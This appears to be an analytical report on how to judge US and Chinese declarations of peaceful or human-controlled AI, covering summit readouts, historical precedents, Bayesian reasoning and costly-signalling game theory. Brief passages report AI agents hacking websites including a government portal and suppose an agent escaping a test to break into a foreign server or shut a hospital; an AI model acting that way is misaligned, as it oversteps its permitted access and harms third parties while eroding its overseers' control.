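# Judging a state's declared peaceful intentions for AI in an arms race

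## Why a state's promise of peaceful AI is hard to believe

In November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. Xi called on both countries to ensure that artificial intelligence "always remains under human control", according to People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

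The United States and China lead the world in AI. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that American companies pursue the most capable models with the most advanced chips and fast-growing data centres, while China wants the world to adopt its cheaper, open-source models. Trump has said repeatedly that the nation that leads in AI "wins". He has also called the technology "almost completely good", in a speech covered by Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Rival governments, allies and ordinary citizens have to decide how much to believe such assurances. Important decisions depend on the answer, including whether to slow down, whether to share information about accidents and how much to spend on arms.

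A declaration of purpose is an official statement of what a capability is for, or of what the state will not do with it. Bessent gave the first kind in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions is the second kind. A claim about present purpose is already true or false when an official makes it, but a pledge of restraint concerns future conduct, so the state can break it even if its leader made it sincerely.

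A declaration is credible to the extent that its audience believes it, whether or not it is true, so its credibility can vary with the listener. After an earlier summit with Xi, in Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Beijing has accused Washington of holding Chinese companies back to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Associated Press reported. These accusations are good evidence that each government had low credibility with the other, even while they were holding friendly summits, but they are not good evidence of what the accused government really wants.

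### Why defence can look like attack

Some of this distrust would remain even if both governments were entirely honest. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safe make another less safe, whatever the first intends. The political theorist John Herz, who named the dilemma in 1950, argued that states that fear attack gather power to protect themselves, and that their neighbours, unsure what the power is for, then do the same.

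Suppose states A and B are about equally skilled in AI. A worries about its electricity grid, so it trains a model to find weaknesses in the grid's software before an enemy does, and truthfully announces this purpose. Officials in B note that their own grid runs on much the same software, so the model could find its weaknesses too. They cannot tell from outside whether A will ever use the model against them, and by the time they had proof, their grid might already be down. B therefore trains a similar model, and another that can strike back. Officials in A know their own programme was defensive, so they see no reason for B to need a weapon, assume it plans to attack, and expand their programme. After a few rounds, both states are less safe than when they started, even though neither has lied.

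*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Washington has increasingly seen China's AI development as a challenge from a rival system, while many in China see American talk of security as cover for containing them. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, attributes most of the recent change to the American side, but the mechanism she describes works in either direction. Her second essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, argues that talk of a race encourages policymakers to mistake even precautionary measures for offensive ones.

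Automation could run the same sequence in minutes. American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua warned of a defensive AI system that responds by itself to suspicious activity on a network. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes how the other country might take the automatic response for a deliberate attack and retaliate before officials on either side understand what happened. A malfunction could have the same effect, since, as Xiao points out, a technical failure may be hard to tell from a deliberate act. A government in that position would want the other side to believe immediately that it had not attacked, but it would need to have earned that trust beforehand.

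The security dilemma describes trouble between states that mostly want to be safe. If state A instead intends to coerce state B, then B's fear is correct and its countermeasures are sensible. B has difficulty telling these cases apart because it sees much the same thing in both.

A rival state sees the same thing whether or not a promise of peaceful AI is sincere, largely because AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Suppose a model reads the code of a widely used email server, finds a place where the program accepts a message too long for the memory available, and writes a test message that gives the sender control of the server. The engineers who maintain the server need that message to write a repair and check that it works. An intelligence agency could send the same message to every server whose owner has not installed the repair. The chips, training,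 staff and model output may be identical in both cases, and the difference lies in who receives the output and what they do with it. Xiao notes that AI is speeding up both attack and defence in cybersecurity, and that generative models raise a similar worry about dual-use knowledge in biology.

Military AI is harder to identify from the outside than nuclear missiles were. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars who say that President Kennedy's central question during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, more than whether nuclear-capable missiles were on the island. Intentions were hard to judge even then, but Kennedy had photographs, and a nuclear missile has no civilian use. A photograph of a data centre shows a large building with cooling equipment, but not whether the engineers inside are training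 a medical assistant, a cyberweapon, or one model that can serve as both.

### Four reasons for doubt

Observers can learn little about a state's intentions from its AI hardware, so they have to judge the state making the declaration. A declaration may be a poor guide to what a state does for four separate reasons, and evidence that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

A state with hostile plans has every reason to lie and call them peaceful, so repeating the promise adds little. Better evidence is harder for a liar to arrange, such as internal orders, budgets, the testimony of defectors or the findings of inspectors. Steps that a state with hostile plans would be unwilling to take also help. David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to Trump, thinks no such evidence is available for China. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September 2026, in comments reported by Associated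 Press, contrasting this with the nuclear stand-off with the Soviet Union. He concluded that the United States should not concede the AI race to China. That conclusion depends heavily on his claim about verification, which needs to be assessed separately because it is partly a technical question about what inspectors and intelligence services can detect.

A state may also be sincere when it makes the promise and later change its mind. Xiao describes American policy as treating AI first as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition, and then as a national security priority. This is one Chinese scholar's reading, and new presidents explain some of the change, but the purpose could have shifted without anyone lying at any stage. Proof that a state is sincere now therefore does little to show that it will keep its promise. Anyone judging the promise needs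 to know what the state would gain and lose by breaking it if it pulled far ahead or feared it was falling behind. Dual use adds to the worry, because a state that decides to use a software-repair model for attacks may need to change the model very little.

A state's promise is also hard to believe because the leader who made it may be replaced. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". He had two years left in the White House, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted, and Democrats were signalling that they would press for stricter chip controls in the new Congress due in January. A change of administration has already reversed American technology policy once. The Biden administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule to govern exports of advanced chips worldwide. Trump's Commerce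 Department first announced that it would not enforce the rule and then rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A foreign government that had planned around the rule would have lost it well before the repeal.

Doubt about successors applies differently to the United States and China. Xi faces no term limit, so an American assessing China's promise has less reason to worry about the next election than about his age (he was 73) and a succession process that outsiders can barely see. Either country's promise is better judged by whether it is written into a law or treaty, whether the opposition supports it, and how hard it would be for a successor to drop it than by the leader's character.

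Finally, a state may not control all the people and systems its promise covers. Hürriyet Daily News reported that in 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out online tasks by themselves) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Nothing in the report suggests that the US government wanted this. But a foreign ministry that found such an agent in its network would still have to guess whether the intrusion was an accident or a deliberate operation.

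Government agencies may also fail to follow the state's policy. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that the Commerce Department, which is supposed to enforce the chip limits, had ignored smuggling into China. China faces a similar problem with openly released models. Anybody can download and run them, so Bessent's complaint that attackers are using Chinese models does not by itself show that Beijing is behind the attacks. Just Security adds that the more complex an AI system is, the harder it is to tell who had authority over a decision. To judge whether a state can keep its promise, one can look at its licensing rules, audits, records of past incidents, and whether it punishes companies and officials who break its rules.

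A judge who could read both leaders' minds in Shenzhen would learn whether each meant what he said, but nothing about the next American president or what an AI agent in some company's data centre would do that week. Confusing these reasons to doubt a promise leads to the wrong remedy. If a laboratory has lost control of its system, a hotline and better security may help, but a rival that takes the accident as proof of a lie will probably turn to sanctions or weapons.

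### Two ways to be wrong

A judge will probably have to act before clearing up all four doubts, and may trust a hostile state or suspect one that is peaceful or at least telling the truth. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons, and then ran a vast secret programme to develop them. In December 2002 Iraq declared that it had no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies did not believe it, invaded in 2003 and failed to find the stockpiles they had expected. Their disbelief was mistaken but easy to understand, because Iraq had attacked two of its neighbours and had deceived inspectors before.

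If a government wrongly trusts a rival's promise about AI, the rival could secretly build a dangerous lead while others hold back. Wrongly suspecting an honest rival feeds the arms race, in which, according to Xiao, speed takes priority and governments become wary of sharing what they know about risks. Given the same evidence, a government that is slower to trust will be fooled less often but will turn away more honest rivals, so it needs better evidence to make both errors rarer.

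Misplaced trust is also easier to discover than misplaced suspicion. A government that trusted wrongly will often learn of it, perhaps disastrously, but misplaced suspicion can go unnoticed for decades, because a state that is suspected tends to arm, and its rival then takes the arms as proof that it was right.

Judging a declaration therefore starts with exactly what it says, whom it binds, and whether a state with hostile plans would have said the same thing. The judge then looks at the state's past conduct and at evidence that doesn't depend on its word, corrects for their own bias, and decides how to act given the doubt that remains. A government that means what it says has to work out what would make a rival believe it.

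## Establish what was promised and who is bound by it

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026 produced two differing descriptions of a promise about human control. Bessent's covers military decisions, while Xi's, in China's official account, covers AI in general and does not mention the armed forces. VOA, the US government's own international broadcaster, reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained Bessent's version. Anyone judging whether either country will keep its promise first has to establish what was promised.

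### The parts of a declaration

Somebody has to carry out a promise, so the speaker's authority matters. A president can order the armed forces to follow a pledge, while a treasury secretary such as Bessent can report one but has no power over the generals who would have to change what they do.

The judge should also ask which parts of the state and which AI systems the speaker meant the pledge to cover. A pledge about "military" AI may leave out civilian intelligence agencies, which do much of the hacking in many countries. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would leave out a program that recommends targets to an officer who nearly always agrees.

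Suppose again that state A has a model that finds weaknesses in electricity grid software. Its officials could make four kinds of promise about the model. They could state its purpose ("this model protects our grid"), limit its capabilities ("we will not train it to write working attacks"), limit its use ("we will not run it against another country's grid") or set a procedure for using it ("a named officer will approve every operation").

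When State B would learn of a breach depends on what A promised. Hardly any single act breaks a statement of purpose, since A could store the model's attack code in a military archive and still say its aim is protection. A limit on use is not broken until A attacks, so B may get no warning. If A skips a promised procedure, the evidence is in A's own records, which B cannot normally read. A limit on capability is the most useful promise for B because A would break it in the laboratory, before attacking anyone. But this limit would also hinder A's repairs, since its engineers need working attacks to check them.

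Officials can weaken any of these promises with one word. If they write "should" instead of "will", they express a view of what ought to happen without committing themselves to do it. Words like "appropriate" and "major" let them decide later what the promise covers. Versions in different languages can also differ in meaning. In the English text of the communiqué that established diplomatic relations between the United States and China in 1979, the American government "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, which usually means "recognise". American officials said they would go by the English text.

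In 1979 the two governments agreed on a joint document, but what they have told each other about AI is known mostly from readouts, which are each government's own published accounts of their meetings. The government publishing a readout chooses what to include, and the other does not sign it. A sentence that begins "the two sides agreed" therefore counts for more than one that begins "Xi stressed", and it counts for most when the other government publishes the same thing. If only one readout includes a claim, the other government may have wanted to keep the understanding private, or the first may have exaggerated or misheard.

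The last things to look for in a promise are a date and a way to check whether it was kept. After the Washington summit of September 2026, the White House reported that China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Anyone with the customs figures will be able to tell whether China did so, but the two governments have written nothing so exact about AI. Even on coal their accounts differ, since it does not appear in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the list that Beijing published.

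### India's peaceful explosion

Canada gave India a research reactor, known as CIRUS, under a 1956 agreement in which India promised to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". The United States supplied heavy water for the reactor after India gave a similar assurance. On 18 May 1974 India did what Canada had most feared and used plutonium from CIRUS to explode a nuclear device under the desert in Rajasthan. The Indian government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and could still argue that it had kept its promise.

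Both governments accepted that the promise of 1956 still held, but they disagreed about what "peaceful" excluded. India judged whether an explosion was peaceful by its purpose, and engineers could in principle use one to dig a harbour or break up the rock around a gas field. The idea was less far-fetched then than it sounds now. The United States had been experimenting with such explosions for years, the Soviet Union was still setting off nuclear charges for industry, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India had refused to sign, has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions.

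Canada argued that a nuclear explosive device could not be judged by its intended purpose, because a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's drafters had taken a similar view, so members without nuclear weapons may not acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" for any purpose.

Canada had noticed the gap in its agreement years earlier. In 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would reassess its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material to develop an explosive device. Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements around a "hypothetical contingency". Her reply showed that India had not accepted Trudeau's reading, but Canada continued to cooperate under the old wording. It suspended its help within days of India's nuclear explosion. From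 December 1974 it required its customers to promise not to use Canadian nuclear exports for any explosive device.

Raja Ramanna, who had directed the work on the Indian device, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb. India's claim of "peaceful purposes" had some substance, since it did not rush to build an arsenal and waited until 1998 to test again and declare itself a nuclear-armed state. But under that wording, India could acquire the capability before deciding whether to build weapons.

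A promise of peaceful or defensive AI leaves the same gap. A judge can find such gaps in advance, as Trudeau did, by writing down the act they fear most and checking whether the promise forbids it. If it doesn't, the judge can ask the other government to state that the promise covers that act, and should take a refusal seriously.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI

The two governments have made statements about AI both separately and together. The table lists the main ones up to early December 2026.

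| Date | Declaration | Who stands behind the words | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | AI in general, with a sentence on military use |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy | The United States and more than 50 other states, without China | AI in the armed forces |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement in Lima, Peru | Both governments, in separate readouts | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
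| 25–26 September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Both governments, in separate lists of results | Risks and benefits of AI, and AI incidents |
| 19–20 November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Bessent in an interview, Xi in the Chinese readout | Military decisions (Bessent), all AI (Xi) |

The American-led declaration of 2023 consists mostly of procedures. States that endorse it agree that their armed forces should review AI capabilities for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Senior officials should "effectively and appropriately" oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. The declaration is not legally binding, and it is hard to think of an act that would clearly break it, because each state decides for itself what oversight is appropriate.

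Xi announced China's initiative in Beijing in 2023, a few weeks before the American text took its final form. The initiative covers far more subjects than the American text but is less specific. It calls on all countries, especially major ones, to take a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI. It separately calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that it always remains under human control. Xi used the same Chinese phrase for human control in Shenzhen three years later, but in 2023 it was part of advice on building reliable technology rather than a rule about weapons. He had also said in Washington in September 2026 that the technology must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

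The clearest joint promise is two years old and much narrower. In Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that sentence. The promise is specific enough to judge, because a machine that launched a nuclear weapon without a human decision would break it.

Even so, the sentence would allow an AI system to warn a president that missiles were on their way, estimate how many minutes remained and recommend a reply, as long as the president made the decision. An earlier version of the American declaration, from February 2023, had covered this case by calling for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States dropped the passage from the version it opened to other countries that November.

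The September 2026 agreement is mainly about procedure. Both governments' lists include a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. The dialogue appears in Beijing's list as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which would next meet "in November 2026", and in the White House fact sheet as the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet "by November 2026". American and Chinese officials had already held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

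The US and Chinese accounts of the meeting differ even on what to call the technology. Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, while Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed on his term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry then said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept using "artificial intelligence". The White House had apparently reported a polite response from Xi as an agreement.

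Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that incidents could include both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. A government might want to report an accident quickly, but one behind a deliberate attack would not want to announce it. Until the two sides agree how serious an incident must be to require a report, neither can break the promise by staying silent.

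### The two accounts of Shenzhen

Before he left for China, Bessent expected the two countries to swap "best practices" for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After the trip, he described a limit on what armed forces may do, which is much stronger than an exchange of practices.

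A Reuters report on AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement in three ways in a single CNBC interview. He first said it was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he spoke of both sides agreeing that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

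These promises rule out different things. A ship's gun that detects an incoming missile and fires by itself, because no sailor could react in time, would break the promise about "any" military decision but probably not the ones about major actions. If a general approves an air campaign and an AI system then picks 400 targets and sends drones to destroy them, the general has kept the last promise, because a human was involved in launching the operation. Whether he has kept the first depends on whether each choice of target counts as a decision.

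Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether one approval would cover a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm every strike. The Trump administration has not answered. Even confirming every strike might give humans little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. An officer with ten seconds to review each target would mostly be accepting the machine's recommendations.

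The state news agency Xinhua published the Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), which attributes the sentence on human control to Xi alone. According to the English version in Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese word for "should", *yingdang*, means "shall" in Chinese statutes. In a summary of a leader's remarks it is closer to an appeal, and Xi addressed it to the United States as much as to his own government.

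In the same readout, Trump calls for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence", so the Chinese reporters kept his term for him and used "artificial intelligence" for Xi. A later paragraph covers what both sides agreed, which was to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" and stable relationship. It does not mention AI. The Straits Times, citing the Chinese readout, reported that both sides had "pledged greater cooperation" on AI. This is a fair summary of two separate remarks, but a reader could easily take it for a joint commitment.

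China's silence on military decisions is not a denial. Xi may have agreed in private and preferred not to publish a limit on the People's Liberation Army, or Bessent may have heard Xi's familiar phrase about human control and applied it to military decisions because that subject interested Bessent. The September disagreement over "super intelligence" makes the second explanation more plausible, since American officials then claimed more agreement than Beijing would confirm. But a single dispute over one term is weak evidence, and Xi had already accepted human control over nuclear use in 2024.

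An American readout would help, but the United States had not published one when The Straits Times reported on the meeting. On 28 November TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. The Chinese readout does not mention the dialogue promised for November, so it is also unclear whether that dialogue took place.

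The next opportunity for a joint text is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Until such a text exists, a careful judge can attribute to both governments only the general view that humans should control AI and the narrower nuclear promise of 2024. The military pledge comes from an American official's account of what Xi agreed to.

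### When private companies build the systems

Private companies build most of the AI that these declarations cover, but they made none of the promises. Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for its own officials and soldiers, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If the US Army let a company's model launch a major attack with no human involved, the United States would have broken the promise that Bessent described. It would ordinarily not have broken any promise if the same company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese server, though China could argue that the United States should have prevented this.

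Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for what their private companies do in space and must authorise and supervise it. None of the declarations in the table has a comparable clause.

Xi's promise is broader than Bessent's and sounds more reassuring, but keeping it depends far more on companies, which did not make the promise. A government can carry out a rule about military decisions by ordering its own forces to follow it. It can keep all AI under human control only if the companies that train and run the models do most of the work.

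In the United States, the Trump administration has asked for some of that work through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump signed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September 2026. Officials met company representatives on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls, including ones to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

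Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is weaker than a promise to do so.

The Accord is more specific than anything the two governments have promised each other, and outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company announced its controls on time. But the companies made these commitments to the White House, so China has no standing to complain if they fall short. The milestones also cover how companies control their models, and none limits what an army may do with a model it has bought.

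Washington could turn the voluntary steps into law, which would let it promise more on the companies' behalf. Trump seems unlikely to want that. The same week that Bessent described the military agreement, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported.

Beijing has firmer control over its companies. Since 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the Chinese public. A foreign government can therefore reasonably rely more on China's promises about them, at least for services that the companies run themselves. The same power would let Beijing order a company to help with an attack, so it is evidence that China could keep a promise but little evidence of whether it wants to.

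The incident channel needs the cooperation of companies in both countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. He also thought the channel would need technical staff, and that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A company may hesitate to report a failure if the details could reach a foreign competitor.

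Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company discovers in January 2027 that its agent has shut down a hospital in Shanghai this way. The milestones announced on 3 December do not require the company to tell Washington, and neither government's list of September results requires Washington to tell Beijing.

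## Ask whether a state with hostile plans would say the same

A Chinese government planning to use AI against its rivals could also have issued Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control. An American government with similar plans could have sent Bessent to describe a limit on military AI. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making them, whether they are true or false.

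To decide how much weight to give a declaration, an observer can estimate how likely a peaceful state and a hostile state would each be to make it. If the two estimates are nearly the same, the declaration should hardly change the observer's mind, however solemn its wording.

### How far a statement should move a judge

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. The example below uses invented percentages.

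Suppose that, before seeing new evidence, a judge in state B gives a 50% probability, called their prior, to state A being peaceful. A then announces that its model for finding weaknesses in electricity grid software is purely for defence. The judge thinks that 95% of peaceful states in A's position would say this, and so would 90% of hostile ones. Out of 100 peaceful and 100 hostile states, 95 peaceful states and 90 hostile ones would make the announcement, so 95 of those 185 states would be peaceful. The judge's probability that A is peaceful therefore rises from 50% to about 51%.

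Now suppose that A instead gives B a list of the weaknesses the model has found, so that B can repair its own grid. A hostile state would lose weaknesses it could have attacked, so the judge thinks only 20% of hostile states would do this, perhaps after taking the best ones off the list. Some peaceful states would refuse too, for fear of revealing how their model works, and the judge guesses that 60% would agree. Out of 100 peaceful and 100 hostile states, 60 peaceful and 20 hostile ones would hand over a list, so the judge's belief that A is peaceful rises to 75%. If A then does something equally telling, such as opening its laboratory to B's engineers, the judge should reach 90%, because 36 peaceful states and only 4 hostile ones would have done both.

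| What A does | Belief of a judge who starts at 50% | Belief of a judge who starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a peaceful purpose | 51% | 21% |
| Hands over the list | 75% | 43% |
| Hands over the list and opens the laboratory | 90% | 69% |

Whatever the judge believed before, each act multiplies the odds that A is peaceful by three (60 divided by 20), and the announcement multiplies them by about 1.06. Two judges can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about A, because they started with different odds.

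The second act adds this much only if it is independent of the first, meaning that a hostile state that had already handed over a list would still have only a 20% chance of opening its laboratory. The visit would add little if a state that had doctored its list could just as easily tidy up the laboratory before the visitors came, and repeating the announcement adds even less.

Silence can be more informative than a routine assurance. On the same figures, 5 of the peaceful states and 10 of the hostile ones would not make the announcement, so a judge who started with a 50% estimate that the state is peaceful should lower it to 33% after hearing nothing. The judge should also allow for innocent reasons for silence. If A never publishes limits on its armed forces, its silence about this one is much weaker evidence.

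A promise can also be easy to believe and still be weak evidence of whether a state is hostile. Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is probably an example. Few leaders, even those who hope to bully their neighbours, would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. An American can therefore reasonably expect China to keep the pledge without taking it as a sign that China is peaceful.

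There haven't been enough hostile states with advanced AI to count these percentages, so anyone judging the declaration has to estimate them by imagining what a hostile state would gain from being believed and what it would have to give up.

### Four ways to attach a cost

A government that wants to be believed can add a costly signal, an act or pledge whose cost helps to show its intentions or changes its incentives. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by arranging to bear a cost later if they break their word, or they can sink costs by giving up something now that they will not get back. Fearon's main example of tying hands is the audience cost, the penalty that voters or other states impose on a leader who breaks a public promise.

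These kinds of cost differ in whether the state incurs them now or later, and in whether the amount depends on what it does afterwards. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two distinctions make four kinds, and named the missing two installment costs and reducible costs. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
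|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A signs a treaty under which its allies stop selling it chips if it uses AI to attack B |
| Sunk | Now | No | A builds an AI safety laboratory in a neutral country and gives it away |
| Installment | Later | No | A commits itself to paying the laboratory's staff for 20 years |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A deposits money with a neutral bank, which returns it if A has not attacked B |

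Real signals often combine these two effects. Generals who mobilise an army spend money they cannot recover and also improve their chances in a war, which makes backing down less attractive. Slantchev (2005) modelled both effects together in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* and found that states could bluff, which they could not do in models with only one of the effects.

A judge should therefore ask what else the state's spending bought. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which make a threat of war more believable because they reduce the harm a war would do to the government that built them. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Nikita Khrushchev received the report just before he wrote to Kennedy proposing a settlement.

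The same effect is a problem for a state that wants to seem peaceful. If A spends billions on protecting its grid from cyberattack, it may offer the spending as proof that its AI programme is defensive. But B will notice that A would also suffer less from retaliation if A attacked first.

### A game in which the hostile state pays more

*Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper by the AI governance researchers Patell and Guest, uses a simple game to test which of the four costs could reassure a rival. In the game, state A, which stands for the United States, is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. State B fears this and could start a war now to prevent it.

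A knows whether it is peaceful or hostile, but B has only a prior belief about which. A moves first and chooses how large a signal to send. B sees the signal and either attacks, which ends the game, or waits. If B waits, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to dominate B or leave it alone.

The payoffs below use invented numbers, with 20 for the loss from war and 100 for a hostile state's gain from dominance. They leave out what a state loses by sending the signal.

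| Outcome | Peaceful A | Hostile A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks now | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| B waits and A dominates it | 0 | +100 | Worse than −20 |
| B waits and A leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B would fight if it were sure A would dominate it, and wait if it were sure A would not. Both a peaceful A and a hostile A want B to wait, but a hostile A wants this much more.

Suppose B will attack unless A pays a sunk cost. If A is peaceful, its only benefit from paying is avoiding a war that would leave it 20 worse off, so it will pay up to 20. If A is hostile, it avoids the same war and later gains 100, so it will pay up to 120. A hostile state would therefore pay any price that a peaceful state would. If A paid 50, B should be alarmed, because a peaceful state would have preferred the war. A sunk cost therefore cannot produce a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which peaceful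 and hostile states act differently and so reveal which they are.

Sunk costs can work better for threats, which were Fearon's subject, than for promises of peace. A state that will fight for territory usually values it more than a bluffer does, so it will often accept a higher sunk cost to be believed. But a state that lies about its peaceful intentions has more to gain from being believed than a sincere one does.

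Like sunk costs, installment costs don't show that A's intentions are peaceful, because A owes the money whatever it does to B. A hostile state would agree to pay the safety laboratory's staff for 20 years if that gave it time to become dominant.

A penalty for breaking the promise works differently because it changes what a hostile state wants to do later. If the penalty for dominating B is 60, a hostile A still comes out 40 ahead and breaks its word. If the penalty is 100 or more, A has nothing to gain by dominating B. Both types then make the promise and keep it, which is called a pooling equilibrium. B still can't tell which type it is facing, but it doesn't need to, because neither type will try to dominate it.

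The same arithmetic applies to reducible costs, so A would have to deposit at least 100. But in Patell and Guest's model, A also loses the deposit if B attacks anyway, so a peaceful state that doubted whether a deposit would calm B might reasonably decide not to make one.

In one version of the game, a large penalty does reveal who is hostile. Suppose a hostile A counts leaving its advantage unused as a loss of at least 20, because it fears that its rivals will catch up. If the penalty for domination is 120 or more, A does at least as well by fighting now as by signing the promise, whether it would then keep the promise or break it. Only a peaceful A signs, so B learns something when A refuses.

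### Why today's penalties may not bind a dominant state

A penalty of 100 must still matter as much to A on the day it could dominate B, but by then A may be far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose A's allies would stop trading with it if it broke its promise, and A would lose 150 today as a result, which is more than enough to deter it. If AI then multiplies the size of A's economy by five while the trade stays the same, the loss might matter to A only as much as 30 does now. If A were hostile, it would then break its promise and come out 70 ahead. B can foresee this, so the promise may not reassure B even now, while the penalty is still large enough.

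Audience costs have the same weakness. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. Other governments normally punish a state that cheats by refusing to deal with it in future, but a dominant state might not need them. Patell and Guest think cheating would still do such a state some harm, since a country that grew rich peacefully could keep a good reputation that a tyrant would lose, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

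Evidence about A's character weakens in a similar way. A's good behavior while its rivals can retaliate may be a poor guide to how it would act if they couldn't. A's intentions could also change as its power grew.

### How far to trust the game

The pessimistic result about promises depends on several assumptions, most importantly that A will certainly be able to dominate B. Patell and Guest themselves say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, partly because A would have to reduce the harm from B's retaliation to a level A could bear. Against a nuclear-armed rival, that could mean finding and stopping almost every missile, including those on submarines.

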